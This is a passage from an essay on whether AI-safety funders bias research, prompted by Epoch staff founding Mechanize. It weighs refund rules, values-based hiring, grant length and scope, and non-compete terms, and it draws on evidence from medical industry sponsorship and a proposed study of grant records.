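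Funders can cite busy staff or a change of strategy to hide their real motives, but they also give these reasons when no view about AI is at stake. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Research — Exit Grant* describes a final $150,000 grant to a group that was trying to improve how science works. Open Philanthropy had given less attention to science policy than it expected and no longer felt able to evaluate the group properly. Good Ventures' reasons in 2024 are also fairly believable, because they included the unflattering admission that it was probably giving up significant opportunities to do good.

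### Returning money when views change

Mechanize's critics worried instead that funders were too permissive. Several members of the safety community suggested ways to stop grantees from using safety money for other ends, or at least make it harder.

One person suggested that an organization whose views change should offer to return its unspent grants or pass them on to somebody else. He said it may have a moral duty to return what is left if the donor would not have funded it for so long knowing that its views would change before the money ran out. He compared this to a progressive campaign group that moves towards the centre, which he said should not spend progressives' donations on its new message.

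He avoided saying that Epoch owed anyone a refund. He thought it had shifted less than the campaign group, and that its donors had arguably received the forecasts they paid for. By his test, the answer is fairly clear for Epoch's main funder, which gave it another large grant after Jaime Sevilla made his views public. Some small donors might have answered differently. But a refund would have taken money from the people still producing Epoch's data rather than from the three who left.

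It is also unclear what would have triggered the refund. Sevilla had changed his mind several times, and his staff disagreed with him and with each other. A director who knew that the institute could lose its reserves if he announced a change of mind would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and the donors needed him to be open about his views in order to use the rule.

Another participant tested the proposal by asking whether 80,000 Hours, which had decided to focus on AI, should refund its donors. A donor who gave to help people find jobs in global health has a stronger claim than most of Epoch's donors, because 80,000 Hours was changing its work while Epoch was still collecting the same kind of data. The participant noted that 80,000 Hours' main funder might support the change. If a main funder's support is enough, Epoch doesn't owe refunds either, but if every donor's expectations count,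 80,000 Hours probably owes more refunds than Epoch does.

Asking Epoch but not 80,000 Hours for a refund would only make sense if organizations were allowed to become more worried about AI on donors' money, but not less worried. Funding would then depend on what grantees conclude. A refund rule could avoid this by applying only when an organization abandons the work it promised, regardless of what it now believes. That rule would be fair, but it would not have applied to Epoch.

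Returning money can be very expensive for a charity. After FTX's bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone, Lightcone gave back about half of what it had received from FTX's fund and spent another 15 percent on lawyers. It needed $1.7 million from Jaan Tallinn and an associated fund to pay the settlement, partly as an advance on later donations. The proposal that Epoch return money was milder, since it covered only unspent funds and would have been voluntary. Still, an institute that may have to return its reserves at any time cannot safely promise anyone two years' salary.

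### Choosing people who share the funder's values

Others thought the mistake came earlier, in the hiring. One argued that employers should consider what people are likely to do later with the skills and contacts they gain. He did not want to exclude everyone with unusual opinions, and would have trusted somebody diligent, honest and wise even if their views were the opposite of his. But he thought shared values matter a good deal when someone lacks those qualities.

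A funder could apply the idea by asking an institute how it chooses its staff, or by declining to support one whose leaders did not share the funder's concerns. At Epoch, this might well have excluded Matthew Barnett, who was open about his doubts, but probably not Sevilla, who says he became sceptical only after helping to start Epoch. One commenter doubted that philosophical agreement was the right thing to look for, and thought a strong attraction to money was a better warning sign.

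The main objection is that an institute cannot forecast AI well if it hires only people who already hold a particular view of it, because its reports will repeat that view. Suppose that, of 100 qualified forecasters, 50 put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, 30 at 10 percent and 20 at 40 percent. Their average is 11.5 percent. An institute that hires only those who say at least 10 percent will report an average of 22 percent, even if all of them are sincere.

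The bias gets worse over time. If reassuring evidence appears, some of those forecasters should lower their estimates, but anyone who falls below 10 percent no longer belongs at the institute. They may leave or keep quiet, so the institute's average will stay high regardless of the evidence. Readers who know about the rule will rightly ignore the number. The funder will lose too, because it will be paying for forecasts that only repeat its own opinion.

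Outside critics already allege this, but they have to infer it from who does and doesn't get grants. If funders required grantees to hire believers, the critics could quote the grant agreement as evidence.

Supporters of shared values rightly reply that sceptics already face a financial temptation. AI companies and their investors pay people who think faster progress is good, often far more than a charity can, and the payments depend on their continuing to think so. A funder that ignores this does not get a neutral institute. But choosing people because they worry about AI risk would add a second bias without removing the first. The institute's forecasters would be too pessimistic and those at the startups too optimistic, and an outsider would have no good way to correct for either.

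One option is to select people for their conduct rather than their beliefs. Someone can think that advanced AI is decades away and still think it dangerous. One commenter thought the risk of extinction was low, though at least one in a thousand, and considered even that very bad. Such people could make an institute's forecasts more varied without wanting to speed AI up. But a rule against founding AI companies also discourages the most confident sceptics from applying. A strong rule may keep out all of these sceptics, who are the most likely to disagree with the institute, but if the rule is weak the institute may lose staff to startups.

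### Shorter grants and narrower ones

With a shorter grant, the funder decides on renewal sooner, so it can respond to a change in the organization's views or plans within a year instead of two or three. AI develops quickly, so an institute may also change faster than, say, a charity that distributes malaria nets.

Shorter grants would have made little difference at Epoch. Going by Epoch's own dates, Open Philanthropy gave it general support every April from 2023 to 2025, so the funder could already reconsider about once a year. Besiroglu and Erdil would also have been just as free to resign under a shorter grant.

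Frequent renewals also increase the funder's power. A director who is always a few months from the next decision has more reason to avoid annoying the person who makes it, and will find it harder to recruit people who want secure jobs. The extra reviews would take more of the funders' staff time, which is already scarce. Short grants are more useful when the grantee is new or the funder has doubts about it. Open Philanthropy was unsure about MIRI but could still support it with a small first grant, and it gave much more the following year.

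Project grants limit what the money can be used for, rather than how long the funding lasts. If Open Philanthropy had paid Epoch only for particular datasets, it would not have paid for the podcast and newsletter in which staff argued for automation. It could also have refused to pay for work on benchmarks, but it chose to pay for improvements to FrontierMath, the project most useful to an AI company. Even with project grants, staff would have learned the same skills and taken them to Mechanize.

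A narrow grant also doesn't stop the public from holding a funder responsible for the rest of what a grantee does. Moskovitz said many people in San Francisco blame him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he had not voted for. His foundation had made a grant in 2019, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin. A public clarification helped only a little. Similarly, Open Philanthropy had separated LessWrong from the rest of Lightcone's work in 2023, but LessWrong still lost its funding when Good Ventures objected to Lightcone as a whole.

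The objection to relying on project grants is that the funder then chooses the questions. If it pays for studies of how fast AI is improving but never for studies of what might slow it down, it can get a one-sided picture of AI without interfering with any answer. An institute that depends on project grants, unlike one with general support, also has to persuade the funder before it can follow up an unexpected result. That will be hardest when the result makes the funder's other grants look less important.

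### Limits on later commercial use

The remaining proposal was to restrict what people may do with funded work after they leave. An employment contract could bar staff from founding or joining an AI company for some period. A licence could require a company to pay for benchmarks or software that a charity had developed. A confidentiality rule could stop former staff from exploiting what people had told them in private.

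A ban on founding companies is the only one of these that might have stopped Mechanize, but it is also the hardest to defend. Many jurisdictions limit such contracts or refuse to enforce them, and "cashing in on the AI boom" is too vague for a contract term. Critics also asked who would sign such a contract. Some good researchers would refuse in order to keep their options open, and those who expected AI to be hugely beneficial would have the most to give up.

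It would also be hard to write a ban that covered the right companies. A ban on all AI startups would include those that work on safety, while a ban on only those that speed up AI would require someone to decide which ones do. That person would probably be more lenient with a founder who shared the funder's fears.

A licence is fairer because it does not depend on anyone's beliefs. Epoch could have charged Mechanize and a safety group the same price for the same software, or refused both. But Mechanize sells environments that its own engineers build, and its founders took mostly experience from Epoch. A licence on charity-funded benchmarks would not have covered FrontierMath's main set of problems either, because OpenAI had paid for and owned them. To prevent that arrangement, Epoch's safety funder would have had to restrict the work Epoch did for other clients.

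The best argument for a confidentiality rule is that forecasters depend on trust. People at AI companies and safety groups will tell an institute less if they think its staff may soon compete with them. A supporter of such rules compared forecasters to journalists, who may disagree about politics but agree not to take bribes from the people they write about. The same standard could apply to forecasters whether they think AI will kill everyone or cure cancer.

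Nobody showed that Mechanize's founders had misused private information, so this rule would not have stopped them. Conditions that treat sceptics and believers alike would probably have left all three free to start their company. To prevent it, a funder would have had to restrict lawful work or select people by their beliefs. One participant in the discussion put some of the responsibility on the funders, arguing that Barnett had never hidden his opinions and that Epoch's donors, if worried by them, could have asked for a guarantee before paying.

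## How much these cases can prove

There are three ways safety philanthropy could make AI researchers sound more alarmed than the evidence warrants. Funders could refuse to renew the grants of people because they stopped worrying. They could choose worried people to begin with. Or grantees could guess what a funder wants to hear and keep quiet about their doubts about the risk, so the funder never has to refuse anyone.

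Grantees who changed their minds in public are direct evidence only about whether funders punish grantees for doing so. They can't directly show whether funders reject applicants who already hold such views, or whether other grantees keep quiet about them, because these grantees had already been selected and did speak up.

### Bias without punishment

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how selective funding misled cardiologists about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged these drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks to find out. A more cautious group at Harvard counted deaths, which takes years. Drug companies mostly funded researchers who used the quick method. Those researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels,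 and their method became standard even among people without industry funding. A large trial then found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, they had killed at least tens of thousands of patients.

Morganroth held his views before any company paid him, so the money did not corrupt him. Winkle is the closest medical counterpart to a safety grantee who changes sides. When he noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. His case shows that the companies punished a change of mind, but Holman and Bruner think most of the harm came from how companies selected which researchers to fund.

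They support this with a simulation of 20 researchers choosing between two treatments, one of which works 50 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. Each researcher's methods make a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company pays for extra experiments by researchers whose methods make the worse treatment look better than it is, and newcomers tend to copy whoever runs the most experiments. Nobody changes their beliefs or methods to please the company, yet its money makes the group less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect disappears if everyone uses equally accurate methods, because the company then has nobody to favour.

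Adding an independent funder can make this worse. If it supports the most productive researchers, it will often support the ones the company favoured, who are productive because it funded them. A new AI safety donor who looks for impressive publication records could likewise end up backing people Coefficient Giving chose years earlier.

Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals gives some evidence of how it selects people. The funder wrote that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve an applicant's chances, but that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. It invited research on how good the evidence is for important claims about risk, which a sceptic could do well. But it also judged applications by whether they had a plausible strategy for making a catastrophe less likely or less severe, and someone who expects to find that the danger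 is small may struggle to describe such a strategy. The call closed in January 2026 and the funder moved staff time towards identifying and filling gaps itself, so outsiders have fewer rejected applicants to ask.

Silence is even harder to observe. Political scientists faced the same problem in studying whether the US Congress controls regulators. Weingast and Moran's *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* includes the rarity of congressional hearings about agencies among the usual evidence that it doesn't. But an agency that anticipates what Congress would punish gives it little reason to hold a hearing. According to *Bureaucratic discretion or Congressional control*, Wikisum's summary of their 1983 study of the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency and an obedient one therefore usually look the same from outside. Similarly, a funder that has never punished a sceptic may be tolerant,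 or its grantees may keep their doubts to themselves because they expect punishment.

Grantees can also be afraid without good reason. Two researchers who criticized the methods of existential risk research said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over their paper, partly because of arguments about whether funders would stop supporting them. Some senior scholars apparently feared that Open Philanthropy would refuse to fund them. One of the two researchers seems to have agreed later that there was not enough evidence to justify this fear, although they had asked the scholars for evidence. Other effective altruists who complained of a chilling effect pointed out that it would leave few examples, because people would not publish. But there would also be few examples if the effect did not exist.

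Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence when it chooses whom to work with. A formal guarantee of independence can stop a funder from changing a report, but it offers little protection against an author softening the report in advance.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Even as evidence about punishment, a few renewals prove less than they seem to. Suppose that a funder practising conclusion-conditioned grantmaking renews 30 percent of grantees who turn sceptical, while a neutral funder renews 80 percent. These figures are invented. A reader begins by thinking that a particular funder is equally likely to be either. After *n* renewals and no refusals, the probability that it is neutral is

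0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 0.3ⁿ).

One renewal raises this probability from 50 to 73 percent, while one refusal would have lowered it to 22 percent. Three renewals raise it to 95 percent, but they are strong evidence only if the reader hears about every case and each decision is independent of the others.

Funders publish their grants but not their refusals. Suppose outsiders learn of every renewal but only one refusal in ten, usually because the grantee was famous enough for people to notice. For every 100 sceptical grantees, the conditioning funder makes 30 renewals and 70 refusals, seven of which become known. Renewals then make up 30 of its 37 known cases, or 81 percent. For the neutral funder, they make up 80 of 82, or 98 percent. The two funders now look much more alike, so a renewal does little to tell them apart.

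Decisions are not independent either. Three grants to one institute, made by the same staff for the same reasons, provide little more evidence than one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the second and third decisions repeat the first, and that otherwise the funder makes each decision separately.

| Assumption | Chance the funder is neutral after one renewal | After three renewals |
|---|---|---|
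| Every case comes to light and decisions are independent | 73% | 95% |
| Every case comes to light, but later decisions may repeat the first | 73% | 80% |
| Decisions are independent, but only one refusal in ten comes to light | 55% | 64% |

If no refusals became public and nobody knew how many grantees had turned sceptical, the reader's estimate would stay at 50 percent however many renewals there were.

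Coefficient Giving is known to have renewed a sceptic's general support only once since Mechanize launched, with its October 2026 grant to Epoch, so the actual record is closer to one renewal than to three. Someone who accepts the invented rates should therefore be between 55 and 73 percent confident that Coefficient Giving is neutral, before considering other reasons it might have had to renew.

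A critic can defend the charge by assuming a figure higher than 30 percent. If a conditioning funder renews 60 percent of sceptics, one renewal moves the reader only to 57 percent. But that makes the charge much milder, because most sceptics would keep their funding.

### Other reasons to renew

Coefficient Giving may have renewed Epoch's funding because it needed the data. Suppose a funder that conditions grants on grantees' views would still have a 75 percent chance of renewing an institute whose data it could not get elsewhere. A renewal would then raise the chance that the funder is neutral only from 50 to 52 percent. Nora Belrose's grant may provide a better test when it ends, because many other groups do similar research, so her funder could replace her more easily.

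Funders may also fear looking vindictive. If Coefficient Giving had dropped Epoch soon after the quarrel over Mechanize, critics could have cited it as retaliation. A conditioning funder that renewed 70 percent of sceptics when people were watching would be hard to distinguish from a neutral one, and three independent renewals would raise the reader's confidence that the funder was neutral only to 60 percent. Cases where a researcher's change of mind attracted no attention are therefore more informative, but harder to find.

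Money that a funder had already committed does not count as a renewal. Coefficient Giving often funds grantees for several years at a time, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice about one of its grant programmes. In its governance call, however, Coefficient Giving proposed first grants of one or two years, typically at $200,000 to $2 million a year, before it would consider a renewal. A sceptic at a newly funded group would therefore face a renewal decision fairly soon.

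A refusal can also mislead readers about how a funder responded to a grantee's opinions. Under the same call, Coefficient Giving held general support to a higher standard than project grants and expected an organization's plans to resemble its earlier successes. It advised organizations with very different plans to apply for a project grant instead. A grantee that changed its plans along with its opinions could therefore receive a project grant instead of general support under a rule that applied to all applicants.

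### What medicine can measure

Medical researchers have much better evidence on whether funders get the results they want. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that each compared studies sponsored by drug or medical device makers with studies that had other funding. Two assessors selected the papers and extracted the data. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

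Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked well (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies reported good results, about 64 percent of the industry studies would. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Industry studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results.

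Standard quality checks did not explain the difference. Industry studies were about as good as other studies at assigning patients to treatments at random and following them up, and better at hiding who received which treatment. Quality checks could also miss bias in AI forecasts. A reviewer might find no mistakes in work a safety funder paid for, even if the funder influenced which questions the researchers asked or which results they published.

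Companies might also get better results because they sponsor better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) accounts for this by comparing trials of the same pair of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug's advantage over the alternatives was 49 percent larger when its manufacturer was involved.

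Oostrom also tested whether selection explained the 49 percent effect. Companies did tend to sponsor better drugs and test them against weaker competitors, but the effect remained after allowing for both. Most of it was due to publication bias, because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The effect was smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials before running them. The medical evidence therefore gives at least as much reason to worry about selection and unpublished findings as about punishment by funders.

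Antidepressant trials differ from AI safety research in several ways that limit the comparison. Researchers can repeat the trials and measure patients on common scales, but nobody can run a trial to find out whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.5 percent or 20 percent. If safety grantees give higher estimates than other researchers, the grants may have influenced them, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to seek the grants.

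There is also no obvious neutral comparison group. Medical researchers usually treat studies with nonprofit funding, or none, as the benchmark, but here the nonprofit funder's influence is what is in question. The main alternative source of money is AI companies, which have the opposite interest. In Oostrom's results, the sponsorship effect was 39 percent where some of the trials had no industry sponsor, but 83 percent where all of them had one. Comparing safety grantees with company researchers could similarly exaggerate how far safety money distorts research, because company money may distort it in the opposite direction.

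The funders' motives also differ, since a drug company loses sales if its product fails, while a donor who fears AI should be relieved to learn that it is safe. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* distinguishes financial interests from the beliefs and experiences that every researcher has, and compares industry sponsorship to a megaphone that amplifies the sponsor's interests. A donor's grants can similarly amplify a sincere belief, so having no product to sell makes deliberate suppression less likely but does little to prevent selection.

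### A study of grant records

A researcher could use public records to test much more thoroughly whether funders punished sceptics. The sample should come from lists of grants rather than lists of controversies, so that it includes little-known sceptics. There are enough grants to make this worthwhile. A copy of Coefficient Giving's AI fund page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gives a total of more than 480 grants. For 2025, Manifund counted 226 grants by Coefficient Giving, 89 by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and 234 through its own platform, though the public lists are incomplete.

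The study would include grants for research or public analysis that ended at least 18 months ago, and exclude grants for advocacy. It would treat each renewal decision as a separate case, but account for the relationship between decisions about the same grantee.

Two coders would then independently read what the lead researchers published before the first award and between that award and the renewal decision, without seeing names or knowing who got more money. They would rate each researcher's estimate of catastrophic risk and preferred speed of AI development on separate five-point scales. A grantee who moved at least two points towards low risk or faster development would count as having diverged in view. The coders would record separately whether the grantee had begun work that speeds AI up. They would mark people who published no opinion as unknown instead of assuming that they agreed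 with the funder.

A researcher would need to pair each grantee who diverged with one whose views stayed the same. The two should have the same funder, field and type of grant, similar annual sums, and grants that ended within a year of each other. The researcher should also compare how much each had published and how easily the funder could have replaced them. Close matching can change the result. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* found that 40 percent of industry-supported reviews recommended the new drug without reservation, against 22 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier comparison by the same researchers, which matched reviews closely by drug and disease, did find a significant difference.

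The main outcome would be whether the grantee received a new award within 18 months of the old one ending. Exit grants and money committed before the change of view would not count. The researcher would also compare the new award's annual amount with the previous grant's, adjust for growth in the funder's AI budget, and note any switch from general support to a project grant. The public lists do not show whether grantees asked for a renewal, but the researcher could message each of them to find out.

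The three views of the funders predict different patterns:

| What changed since the award | Outside critics expect | Funders expect | Insiders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grantee's view moved towards low risk or faster AI, but the work stayed the same | Clearly fewer renewals than comparison grantees | About as many | About as many |
| The grantee began work that speeds AI up | Fewer renewals | Fewer renewals, or narrower grants | About as many, with no new conditions |
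| The grantee became more alarmed | At least as many renewals | About as many | No more, and perhaps fewer for those who campaign against AI companies |

Only grantees whose work began to speed AI up would separate the funders' view from the insiders'. There may be very few of them.

Small numbers would limit the rest of the study too. If the true renewal rates were 30 percent for sceptics and 80 percent for comparison grantees, a study with about 15 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. With rates of 60 and 80 percent, it would need about 80 in each group. If 3 percent of Coefficient Giving's 480 grants went to people who later turned sceptical, there would be only about 14 cases, enough to detect a severe penalty but probably not a mild one.

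Before collecting any results, the researcher should therefore decide how small a gap counts as "about as many" and publish that threshold with the coding rules. Otherwise readers could mistake an uncertain result for a reassuring one. Cochrane found no clear difference in how industry and other studies reported harms, but its estimate came from four papers and had a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93. That range is consistent with industry studies being anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable results on harms.

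Grant records would not reveal who kept quiet, but an anonymous survey might. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who had tested ways to improve diet, exercise and other health behaviour whether funders had tried to suppress their findings. They asked about governments and charities as well as companies. *Pandora's Box*, a summary of the survey, reports that 104 researchers responded, half of those approached. A similar survey of safety grantees could cover whether they had dropped or softened a sceptical argument because of a funder, and whether anyone at the funder had given them a reason to. Someone with no grants to give should run it, and should include people who have left the field, because they have less to lose by answering.
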